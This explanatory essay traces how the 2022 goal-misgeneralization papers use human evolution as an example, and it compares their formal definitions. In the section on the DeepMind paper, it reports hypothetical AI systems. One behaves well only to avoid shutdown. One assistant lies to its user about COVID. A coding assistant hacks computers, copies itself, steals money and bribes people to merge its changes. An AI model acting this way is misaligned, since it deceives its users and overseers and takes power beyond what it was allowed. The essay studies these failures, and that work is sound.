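# The human-evolution example in the 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization

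## What is goal misgeneralization, and why is human evolution cited as a case of it?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Two groups of researchers defined the term in 2022 papers and showed examples in working systems. Before that, people who worried about such failures usually cited human evolution as their example.

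Natural selection favours heritable traits that leave more copies of the underlying genes. Biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts how well an organism's genes pass on through its own offspring and through its relatives. For most of human prehistory, a taste for sugar and fat led people to food that kept them alive, and a desire for sex led, often enough, to children. People still have both, but they now buy sweets that harm their health and use contraception to have sex without having children. Producing a contraceptive pill takes chemistry, clinical trials and a supply chain, so humans are using considerable skill to have fewer descendants.

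In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines creatures that, unlike people, care only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and they would give up candy as soon as it reduced their fitness. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and would then kill herself.

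### The evolution argument

The example becomes an argument about AI once a further premise connects selection to machine learning. Writers word it differently, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection works, to a first approximation, like an optimization process that picks organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans it produced do not have fitness as their goal. They pursue other things, such as food, sex and love, which went together with fitness in the ancestral environment.
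3. When the environment changed, those goals and fitness came apart, and humans went on competently pursuing the goals.
4. The training of AI systems resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here: it picks behaviour by a score, over a limited range of situations, without writing that score into the system as its goal.
5. Therefore a trained AI system may, in situations unlike its training, competently pursue goals other than its training objective.

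The conclusion is about what may happen, and people often confuse it with a stronger claim. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two claims. The first, which the essayist hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This second claim goes well beyond step 5 because it is about how bad the outcome would be.

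### How a system can learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called the agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward is the training objective here, meaning the score by which a learning process selects behaviour. Other kinds of machine learning use other scores, such as the error rate on labelled pictures.

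The agent need not represent that score internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that once training is over, a system's actions no longer depend on the training objective but on whatever training left inside the system.

The same paper has an imaginary example that is small enough to show what can go wrong. An agent learns to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training, all the doors happen to be red. A different rule, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, would have handed out the same rewards in every maze the agent saw. Now put the agent into mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. It might go to the door. It might also go, just as reliably, to the red objects. (Or it might flounder, as Hubinger and colleagues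 add in a footnote.)

"Reach something red" is a proxy goal, one that correlates with the training objective during training but can diverge from it later. The change from red doors to blue ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system faces in training and those it faces afterwards. Such shifts are common, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) mention two examples in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint that grew into one of the two 2022 papers. An image classifier that learned to recognize cows from photographs of Alpine pastures typically fails on a cow standing on a beach, and robots that learn in simulation then meet slightly different physics in the real world. An agent can also cause a shift itself, when newly learned skills take it into parts of a game it had never reached before.

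In the red-door mazes, both rules fit the rewards perfectly, so which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at one solution among several that fit the training data. Koch and colleagues list some properties that make an agent more likely to learn a given proxy. The proxy may be simpler than the true reward, it may occur often while the true reward is rare, or it may be easy to predict while the true reward is hard to predict without it. They add that when the true reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be less prone to the failure because it can model that reward better.

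Fitness seems an awkward objective by these standards. It takes generations to measure, whereas a person can tell within an hour whether a meal has satisfied their hunger. Yudkowsky also remarks in his essay that evolutionary theorists need very abstract reasoning to trace how an adaptation affects reproductive success.

### Specification gaming and plain incompetence

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with incompetence or with faulty feedback during training. Suppose a firm trains a new courier by praising him each time he hands a parcel to a certain customer, who is always at her building's reception desk during his first month. After she moves to the fourth floor, the courier still gets through traffic and past security, but he leaves the parcel at reception, where nobody is waiting for it. This is goal misgeneralization because he is still competent and the praise was correct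 every time, but he learned to take the parcel to reception, which during his first month was the same as taking it to the customer.

Suppose instead that the firm moves him to a new district, where he gets lost and is still driving around with the parcel at closing time. This is incompetence, because his ability to make the delivery has failed and nothing in his behaviour suggests he is pursuing a different goal.

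As an example of specification gaming, suppose a different firm pays its courier for every parcel scanned as delivered. The courier scans the parcels at the kerb, throws them into a hedge and still gets paid. The fault lies in the firm's rule, which rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues likewise distinguish specification gaming, which starts from a flawed specification, from goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the specification is correct. Their paper came from the AI company DeepMind, so it is called "the DeepMind paper" here.

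The score gives a practical way to tell these two apart. In the 2022 version of their work, Langosco and colleagues note that a system exploiting a badly written objective scores highly on it, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. In the same way, the hedge-throwing courier gets paid in full, while the courier at reception would get no praise. By this rough test the human case counts as misgeneralization, since a couple who choose to have no children do badly on fitness, though the papers' formal definitions require more than a low score.

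The distinction is not perfectly clear. The same paper acknowledges that a designer may specify a proxy as the objective, see good results in training, and then see the system fail in new situations in much the same way. The objective is still at fault in that case, but an observer who saw only the system's behaviour could have trouble telling.

Koch and colleagues single out this failure among the many in machine learning because of how much damage it can do. An incompetent system can cause accidents, as when a self-driving car does not brake, but they consider the harm limited to such accidents. A system that capably pursues the wrong objective can perform arbitrarily badly on the true one, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

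### From "optimization daemons" to the papers of 2022

The idea predates the term "goal misgeneralization". Much of this discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose wiki entry *Mesa-Optimization* says Wei Dai raised a similar idea in a 2003 mailing-list thread. Langosco and colleagues say that public discussion outside academia, including the analogy with evolution, dates from at least 2016, and they cite two pieces from that year.

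One is Yudkowsky's argument in *Optimization daemons*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital, that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer in its own right. He gives natural selection as the "classic example". Selection worked on DNA until the DNA came to specify brains that could plan. At first the goals of those brains correlated well with reproductive fitness, which is how the brains had come to exist. Then people began to create and share ideas, their capabilities rose quickly, and the correlation stopped being reliable. On this account, humans produced the distribution shift themselves. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that arises in this way a "daemon". He thought the optimization pressure in all the AI systems of the time was probably too weak to create one.

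The other piece is "What does the universal prior actually look like?" by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It is about the Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later essay, credits a post by Christiano for its argument, which is that some short programs simulate entire universes, that agents with preferences of their own are likely to arise in many of these, and that such agents would have reason to skew the predictions in their favour. Evolution appears in this retelling only as the process by which the agents arise, not as an analogy for training a neural network. Of the two strands from 2016, Yudkowsky's therefore leads more directly to the evolution argument.

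In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the idea in machine-learning terms. They coined the term "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The learning algorithm is then the "base optimizer" and the model is a "mesa-optimizer" ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything, although the person who designed it was one. In the biological version, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers, while plants mostly carry out heuristics that selection has fixed in advance.

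In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" says not to expect its comparison with human evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and calls it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. The paper also drops the word "daemon", partly because the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. Still, humans had the advantage of being a real example. The paper's red-door maze was imaginary, and it said that machine-learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

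Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey set out to supply real cases from machine learning. Koch and Langosco had come up with the idea independently, and AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together newcomers to the field, put the team in touch. They trained agents on small video games, changed the games slightly, and reported in a preprint what they believed to be the first explicit empirical demonstrations of the failure. They called it an objective robustness failure, borrowing a term that Evan Hubinger had introduced in 2020, and named the 2019 paper as their main inspiration.

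The revised version, the Langosco paper, appeared in 2022 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, as "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning". David Krueger had joined after the preprint and made major contributions to the writing. The team thanks Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, for proposing the new name and for guidance throughout the project. The team says it adopted the name to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, the problem of a badly written reward. The Langosco paper cites the DeepMind paper as forthcoming. Shah, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar, Mary Phuong, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Zachary Kenton posted the DeepMind paper on 4 October 2022 and revised it that November. The two papers are not fully independent, because Shah guided the Langosco project and proposed the term they share.

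Langosco and colleagues observe that the 2016 discussions and the 2019 paper had focused on goal misgeneralization caused by mesa-optimization. They treat the two as distinct. A system can pursue the wrong goal without running any internal search, and a system that does run one may have the right objective but pursue it in ways nobody wants. They say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. The human case had entered the literature as an example of a narrower case, a learned optimizer with its own goals, whereas the 2022 experiments concern a broader category that anyone can identify from behaviour.

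By then the example also received much less space. The Langosco paper gives it one short passage, cut down from a fuller one in the preprint, and the DeepMind paper does not use it. Both papers present experiments instead. These may have replaced human evolution as support for the argument, or they may only illustrate a conclusion that still depends on the evolution example.

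## What do the 2022 papers say about human evolution?

The Langosco team shortened its passage on human evolution to three sentences for the 2022 conference and did not change them in a final revision in January 2023.

### The 2021 preprint

Koch and colleagues brought evolution into section 2.2 of the preprint, where they explain why a trained system might pursue the wrong objective. They warned that evolution is "very different from SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method for training neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the millions. At each step the training program runs the network on a small random sample of data and works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

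θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the error on the sample, ∇L(θ) for the slope of that error in each parameter, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. Reinforcement learning can work in much the same way, except that the program steps towards more reward. The team trained its own agents with Adam, a refinement of SGD.

Unlike SGD, natural selection has no gradient to follow. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and helpful variants become more common over the generations. Genes also shape behaviour less directly than a network's parameters do, because they guide the growth of a brain that then learns throughout life. Koch and colleagues still thought that evolution was roughly a local optimizer of fitness, meaning that it improves a design through small changes and does not jump to a distant, better one. SGD is local in this sense too,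 so the comparison still holds loosely despite these differences.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the desire for rich food as an example of a goal that diverges from fitness. People still seek out rich food now that it is plentiful, and many become obese as a result. The paper says its keys-and-chests game illustrates this kind of shift, because an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful. It also infers that the problem would matter in complex real tasks.

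In the 2021 preprint's list of limitations, the team wrote that its experiments demonstrated that the failure exists and illustrated some of its causes, but did not prove that it will occur "in problems of interest". For that further claim, the team referred the reader to "good arguments" in section 2.2, which contained the evolution passage and a more abstract account of why systems learn proxies.

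### The conference version

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) retains the point that humans pursue proxy goals but omits most of the discussion that originally surrounded it.

| | 2021 preprint | 2022 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Description of evolution | roughly a local optimizer of fitness | a process that "optimizes for genetic fitness" |
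| Warning about the comparison | "very different from SGD" | none |
| Humans pursue proxy goals | yes | yes |
| Harm after a change of environment | rich food and obesity | none |
| Link to an experiment | keys and chests | none |
| Inference to complex real tasks | yes | none in the passage |
| Reference to Singh and colleagues (2010) | none | yes |
| Sources from 2016 for the analogy | none | Yudkowsky and Christiano, under related work |

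In the first of the three remaining sentences, the team observes that humans, though a product of evolution, tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. In the second, the team adds that when a goal is hard, as maximizing fitness is, a complex environment offers many proxies and sub-goals, many of which are simpler or "more dense" than the goal itself, meaning that feedback on them comes more often. In the third, the team credits the observation to a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh and colleagues, which the preprint had not cited.

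None of the three sentences mentions a change of environment. The 2022 passage still gives eating rich food, in brackets, as an example of a sub-goal, but it no longer mentions obesity. Readers learn that people have goals other than fitness, but they have to know already how supermarkets and the contraceptive pill changed the effects of pursuing those goals. The omission matters because a proxy does no harm if pursuing it always serves the true objective, and the definition of goal misgeneralization requires a new situation in which the system does badly.

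The wording is also loose because the team describes evolution as optimizing for genetic fitness but then measures people by how many descendants they have. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts relatives, so a childless aunt who helps raise six nieces and nephews may have higher fitness than the sentence suggests.

### Where the passage stands in the argument

The three sentences close section 2.2, which is now about the causes of goal misgeneralization, and the experiments begin right after them. Langosco and colleagues open the section with two conditions they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills. Otherwise, reinforcement learning tends to produce a memorized sequence of moves that fails when anything changes, which is incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization. Second, some proxy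 must correlate with the intended objective in training and diverge from it later. This condition follows from the assumption that the system did well in training, because whatever goal it has must then have gone together with high reward there.

The paper says that these conditions are not sufficient, since a system might meet both and still learn the intended objective. But it argues that they are easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and proxies are common in complex environments. Whether a system learns the intended objective therefore depends mostly on whether inductive bias favours a proxy over that objective.

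As in the preprint, the team expects proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective because they are simpler or denser. It then introduces people, food and love with "For example", so the human case here only illustrates why a learner might settle on a proxy.

The example only partly supports the claim that learners prefer dense and simple goals. People's concern for food fits that claim, but it would also fit other explanations. For instance, selection may never have produced an animal that wanted to maximize its fitness, because no early animal had a concept of fitness. Nothing in the passage distinguishes between these explanations. In the discussion at the end of the paper, as in the preprint, the team leaves the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future experiments.

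The passage is also connected to the rest of the paper in a second, less visible way. In the introduction, the researchers warn that people may struggle to foresee what a trained system will pursue *if* complex tasks turn out to be "rife with proxies", citing Hubinger and colleagues. In section 2.2 they drop the "if" and assert that complex environments are rife with proxies, and humans are the only concrete case they offer at that point. The human example thus still lends some support to a general claim, although a weaker one than in 2021. The claim is about how common proxies are, which is a different question from how often a trained system will end up pursuing one.

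The conference version has a shorter evolution passage than the preprint but cites more machine-learning research around it. It supports the expectation that models prefer simpler features with research on inductive bias and on "shortcut learning", the tendency of neural networks to rely on easy cues that happen to work in training. Its related-work section adds research on underspecification, where a deep network could learn many patterns that explain the training data equally well. The preprint cites none of these papers. Because they concern neural networks directly, a reader who rejects the comparison with natural selection can still accept the claim about proxies based on this research. The team still explains the keys-and-chests result by density, since an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, but no longer mentions humans in that explanation.

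The conference version also omits the sentence in the preprint's limitations that referred readers to section 2.2 for arguments about problems of interest. The team now discusses the limitations of its new formal definition instead, such as the difficulty of computing it in large environments.

### The related-work sentence and the last revision

Langosco and colleagues mention evolution once more in the related-work section, where they trace the analogy to 2016 under the heading "Mesa-Optimization". A footnote lists the names people gave the idea at the time, including "subsystem reasoning", "inner optimizers" and "optimization daemons".

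The team describes the human case in two ways. The section on causes introduces humans with "For example", but two sentences later it refers to an "analogy with evolution", as does the section on related work. The difference matters because an example would be an actual instance of a system learning the wrong goal, while an analogy requires some reason to think that natural selection and the training of neural networks are alike in the relevant way. The preprint at least raised that issue with its warning about SGD, but the conference version does not discuss it.

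The final version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2023, has the same three sentences word for word. The preprint server lists it as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) because it was first posted that year. The team did revise other claims. It had written that an agent's behaviour in a coin-collecting game "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right, but changed the verb to "suggests".

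It also added a footnote on mesa-optimization, where a trained model runs its own search. Langosco and colleagues now allow that, on a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization may be equivalent to mesa-optimization with the wrong objective. They explain that they use a separate term to stress the link with other failures under distribution shift and to avoid depending on any notion of optimization. The conference paper had treated goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization simply as distinct behaviours, so the footnote makes the boundary between their subject and the older discussions of evolution less sharp.

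### What Singh and colleagues add

The 2010 paper complicates the use that the Langosco team makes of it. Singh and colleagues work with two functions at two levels. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life from the outside. A reward function supplies the signal from which the agent learns while it is alive. The two need not be the same, and one can ask which reward function would lead to the highest fitness. In symbols, the best reward function is

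R* = argmax_R E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function R, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E denotes the average over the environments and accidents the agent might meet.

Langosco and colleagues report a finding that agents with limited experience or computing power will often do better on the true objective, in this case fitness, when they train on a proxy than when they are rewarded for the objective itself, which is the more obvious approach.

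An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a forager lives for 30 days beside ten patches, only one of which has food. It can't tell in advance which one, and it can dig in one patch a day. It breeds only at the end of its life, and the more meals it has eaten, the more offspring it has. If it learns only from the number of its offspring, it gets no feedback until it is too late to change anything. Each day it has a one-in-ten chance of digging in the right patch, so it can expect three meals in total.

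A second forager has a taste for food and learns from it. It tries a new patch every day until it finds food, then stays there. On average it finds food on day 5.5, halfway between the first day and the tenth, and it eats that day and every day afterwards, for an average of 25.5 meals. It can expect to have far more offspring than the first forager, although it doesn't care about offspring.

A taste for food helps only a forager that can't work out from the start that food leads to offspring. One that could would look for food anyway and do just as well. Yudkowsky's imagined fitness-loving creatures are roughly like this, since they eat because they have reasoned that they must.

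On this account, a proxy goal causes trouble only when the surroundings change. Until then, a limited animal that wants food may leave more descendants than one that wants descendants. Suppose an eleventh patch is added, full of sweet fruit with no nourishment in it. A forager that goes by taste may find it first, settle there and have no offspring, even though its goal has not changed. Whether that goal succeeds or fails depends on which patches are within reach, and the 2022 passage leaves this out of its account of human evolution.

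The finding can also support the Langosco team's expectation. If limited systems do better in training when they follow proxies, then training that selects for high scores will tend to favour those that do. Larger, more capable systems might need proxies less, which would fit the preprint's suggestion that a bigger model may be less prone to the failure where the true reward is hard to predict.

But Singh and colleagues consider an agent that receives a proxy as its reward, while the agent in the Langosco team's experiments receives the true reward throughout and learns to pursue a proxy anyway. Humans seem closer to the first case. Hunger and pleasure work rather like a reward signal that evolution has built in, and people spend their lives learning what satisfies it. Someone who learns to love ice cream has, in one sense, learned exactly what that signal rewards. Singh and colleagues' 2010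 result is therefore fairly directly relevant to why humans have the goals they do, but only indirectly to why a network trained on the correct reward might learn a different goal.

### The DeepMind paper

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues, does not mention human evolution anywhere from its abstract to its conclusion. It does cite, in three places, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that compares evolution with machine learning. In the introduction, Shah and colleagues cite that paper and the Langosco team's preprint as recent work suggesting that a system may pursue an unintended goal even when its specification is correct. They also say that their own definition does not need the 2019 paper's structural assumptions. In the related-work section, they describe mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, in which the learned model runs a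 search with an explicitly represented objective.

They start instead from a general model of how learning can go wrong. Training selects a program from a large family by its score on the training data. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, may both give programs that score well on that data but behave differently on later data. Inductive bias and chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, determine which program training produces. If the program from θ₂ is competent and pursues something unintended, the result is goal misgeneralization. In the red-door maze of 2019, for example, one program goes to doors and another goes to red things. This reasoning needs no comparison with biology, but it shows only that both outcomes are possible. *Goal Misgeneralization* says explicitly that this model does not predict which one training will produce.

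Shah and colleagues support the model with examples from working systems, but they rely on hypothetical cases for the powerful systems of the future. The most abstract case involves two very knowledgeable AI systems. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other has some undesired goal but behaves well for the time being because it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two act identically during training, so they would be indistinguishable even if both scored perfectly.

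A more everyday example is an AI assistant that schedules social events for a woman called Alice. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she usually meets her friends in restaurants, so an assistant with the goal of booking restaurants does as well as one that arranges meetings where she prefers. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call, but the assistant with the restaurant goal reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual place. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID.

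This story follows the same pattern as the one about rich food. A goal correlates with the intended one while conditions stay the same, but then conditions change and the system keeps pursuing its goal skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* extends the point to every feature of the world that happens to be fixed during training, such as the absence of a major war or the low price of clean water in developed countries. Any of these might later change, and a system's goal might turn out to have depended on it.

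In the last hypothetical, a programming assistant learns from human feedback to write useful changes to software, but its actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write good code. Once the system understands its own situation well enough, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call this particular story quite implausible, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

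These cases are weaker evidence than human evolution in one respect, because nobody has observed them. But they are closer to the subject. Each concerns an AI system that people train for a task, so the reader does not have to decide how closely natural selection resembles SGD.

Like Koch and colleagues in 2021, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge a gap in their experiments. They note that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, which therefore provide little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They call for more experiments, for example to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied afterwards.

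## Do humans meet the papers' own definitions of goal misgeneralization?

Both 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization with artificial systems in mind, and neither applies its definition to people. But *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, says its model can apply to any learning system, and natural selection may be one. Whether humans meet the definitions depends heavily on choices that are easy to make when the system is a machine, such as what to treat as the trained system and how low a score must be to count as low.

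### The Langosco definition: agents and devices

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective. When the environment changes, a policy may earn little of that reward yet still act capably, as if it were optimizing a different reward, which they call its behavioural objective.

The difficulty is in the words "as if". With enough ingenuity, an observer can find a goal to fit almost anything, including a stone rolling downhill. The team therefore adopts a test that Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018, which compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. An agent acts to achieve some objective. A device follows a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does next. Since nobody knows beforehand which objective or which rule to consider, the test averages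 over many of each:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and η_agt(R) is the weight given to R before any behaviour is observed. The other line has the corresponding terms for every device d. By the formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, for the trajectories it produces there.

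The same quantities give an estimate of the policy's objective, because the weight on R after seeing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). This estimate requires a model of how an agent with a given objective would behave. One popular choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. One could instead train a new system on R and record what it does, but the team notes that this is intractable in practice.

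Orseau, who joined the project late, tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a system moves up, down, left or right towards a goal square. Each possible objective gave a reward of 1 for one particular square and 0 for the rest. The hypothetical agents headed for their square but sometimes moved at random, and the calculation averaged over every rate of randomness from 0 to 1. The hypothetical devices detected only what lay directly ahead (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal) and had a set response to each, again with some random slips. The team did not train a system for this check. It scripted four kinds of path to imitate what trained systems might do:

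| Scripted path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, system reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, system goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start has moved, system wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal have moved, system reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

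A smaller number means a more probable path. The gap between 14.1 and 30 makes the misgeneralizing path roughly eight million times more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. The result for the wandering path is much closer. That path consists mostly of 50 random moves, and 50 random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, so the devices explain it no better than chance. It counts as device behaviour only because the agents explain it slightly worse, which means the "device" label partly covers behaviour that neither explanation fits.

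The numbers for the misgeneralizing path also closely resemble those for the system that reaches the goal wherever it is. Comparing the two mixtures shows only that a system is pursuing some goal. Only the requirement of low reward distinguishes misgeneralization from success, which matters a good deal in the human case.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights for objectives are hard to choose, that the computation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and that the division into agents and devices does not naturally suit systems of many agents.

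### The DeepMind definition: capability and consistency

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using two provisional notions and no probabilities. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little more training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The model need not represent the goal internally or want it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals.

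Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

The Langosco definition lacks Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the intended task. Suppose the courier who kept leaving parcels at reception were a robot, and the customer had moved behind a heavy door that the robot couldn't open. The robot would still head competently for the desk and earn no reward, so the Langosco definition would apply. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, since no amount of tuning would get the robot through the door.

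They illustrate their definition with an AI assistant that books flights for Alice, the same imaginary user as in their restaurant story. The assistant learns from her past choices and gives each flight a score:

score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

The last feature is 1 if any of the flight is at night and 0 otherwise. The assistant searches for weights that give the flights Alice chose the highest scores, then uses those weights to book new flights. Her true weights are [−1, −5, −3] for cost, stops and night. She likes cheap flights, dislikes flying at night and strongly dislikes stops.

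The training data contain two choices. In one, Alice took a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. In the other, she took a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. Each comparison puts a constraint on the weights:

7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 4θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night

7θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 8θ_cost + θ_stops

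8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 5θ_cost + θ_stops + θ_night

8θ_cost + θ_night ≥ 7θ_cost + θ_stops

Under Alice's true weights, her chosen flights score −10 and −11, while the flights she rejected score −12 or −13. But the weights [1, −5, 2] also satisfy all four constraints, giving her chosen flights scores of 9 and 10 and the rejected ones no more than 3. An assistant with these weights predicts every choice correctly, but its weights imply that Alice likes expensive flights at night. Both sets of weights fit because she took the only non-stop flight each time. A strong dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so they show little about her preferences on price or darkness.

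At test time, the assistant with the weights [1, −5, 2] books the available flight that Alice would like least. In an invented example with two non-stop flights, a daytime flight at 4 scores −4 on her true weights and a night flight at 9 scores −12. On the learned weights they score 4 and 11, so the assistant picks the night flight.

Shah and colleagues assume that "quick tuning" here means setting the three weights by hand. The assistant is then capable of the intended goal, because someone could type in [−1, −5, −3]. It is also capable of finding the most expensive flight, with [1, 0, 0], but not of finding the flight with the fewest daytime legs, for which it has no feature. Its actual behaviour fits [1, −5, 2] and does not fit Alice's weights. (It also fits [0.999, −5, 2] and many others, so the other goal need not be unique.)

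### Genome, brain or species

In Alice's assistant, the same three numbers store what it learned and determine what it does. In humans, these functions are separate. Selection changes which genetic variants are common, so the genome is the closest thing to a network's parameters, but the brain makes the decision to buy a contraceptive.

The division is serious because brains learn too. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) compares the speeds of the two processes. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's capabilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to carry over.) The animals of one generation together perform many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation. Pope concludes that the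 evolution of human capabilities is a bad analogy for how training gives an AI its capabilities.

If the brain is the trained system, its training is the learning of a single lifetime, and its reward is something like pleasure and pain. A couple who use contraception and enjoy their lives may get a high reward, in which case there is no goal misgeneralization. The human example works only if the genome and the brain count as one system, in which the genes are the part that training adjusts and the behaviour is a whole life, including its learning. The DeepMind definition allows this because it covers functions that take a full history of observations as input. But this combined system looks less like most of the agents in the two papers, whose parameters stay fixed during a test.

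The other candidates are smaller or larger than a person. A comment under the forum dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* argues for looking at genes. Human genes make plenty of copies of themselves without giving the people who carry them the goal of copying genes, and the commenter sees no reason why the best design for a gene would include giving them that goal. On this view, humans never had a goal of copying genes to get wrong. The argument is sound about genes, but the Langosco definition is about the behaviour of a policy, and a gene does not act on its surroundings the way a policy does.

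*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a much-discussed forum post, judges alignment at the level of the species. Its author accepts that most individuals may fail to reproduce but considers this irrelevant, because selection works by having many individuals fail. But a species consists of many individuals with competing aims, and Langosco and colleagues say that this kind of system does not fit their framework.

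The forum user tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, arguably in larger quantities than humans. A commenter imagined that people who rely on the human example would be puzzled about why this matters. It hardly matters for the claim that selection *can* produce a creature with goals other than what it was selected for, because one case is enough. It matters more if someone takes humans to be the typical product of evolution, since they are one result out of millions and writers picked them because of how they turned out.

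### Whether fitness is an objective

Both definitions assume that training uses a score to choose between systems. Kaj Sotala argues on LessWrong that fitness is not the score natural selection uses. On his account, selection favours particular traits, which vary by place and time, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He imagines a keeper who breeds moths for pale wings. One gene affects their colour, and 100 moths carry 120 copies of a pale variant and 80 of a dark one. The keeper breeds from all 36 moths with two pale copies, three quarters of the 48 with one of each, and half of the 16 with two dark copies. If every breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, these eggs and sperm carry 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. On average, each original pale copy has left 45 copies and each dark one 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two variants, even though the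 keeper only wanted pale moths and never thought about fitness.

When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds had trouble seeing them, and pale ones took over again once the air cleared. Sotala thinks selection had no single target in such reversals. By the same reasoning, selection favored many separate traits in humans, such as wanting children, protecting them and feeling sexual jealousy, and people still act on most of them. If humans are judged by those traits, they do fairly well, and neither paper's definition of goal misgeneralization applies.

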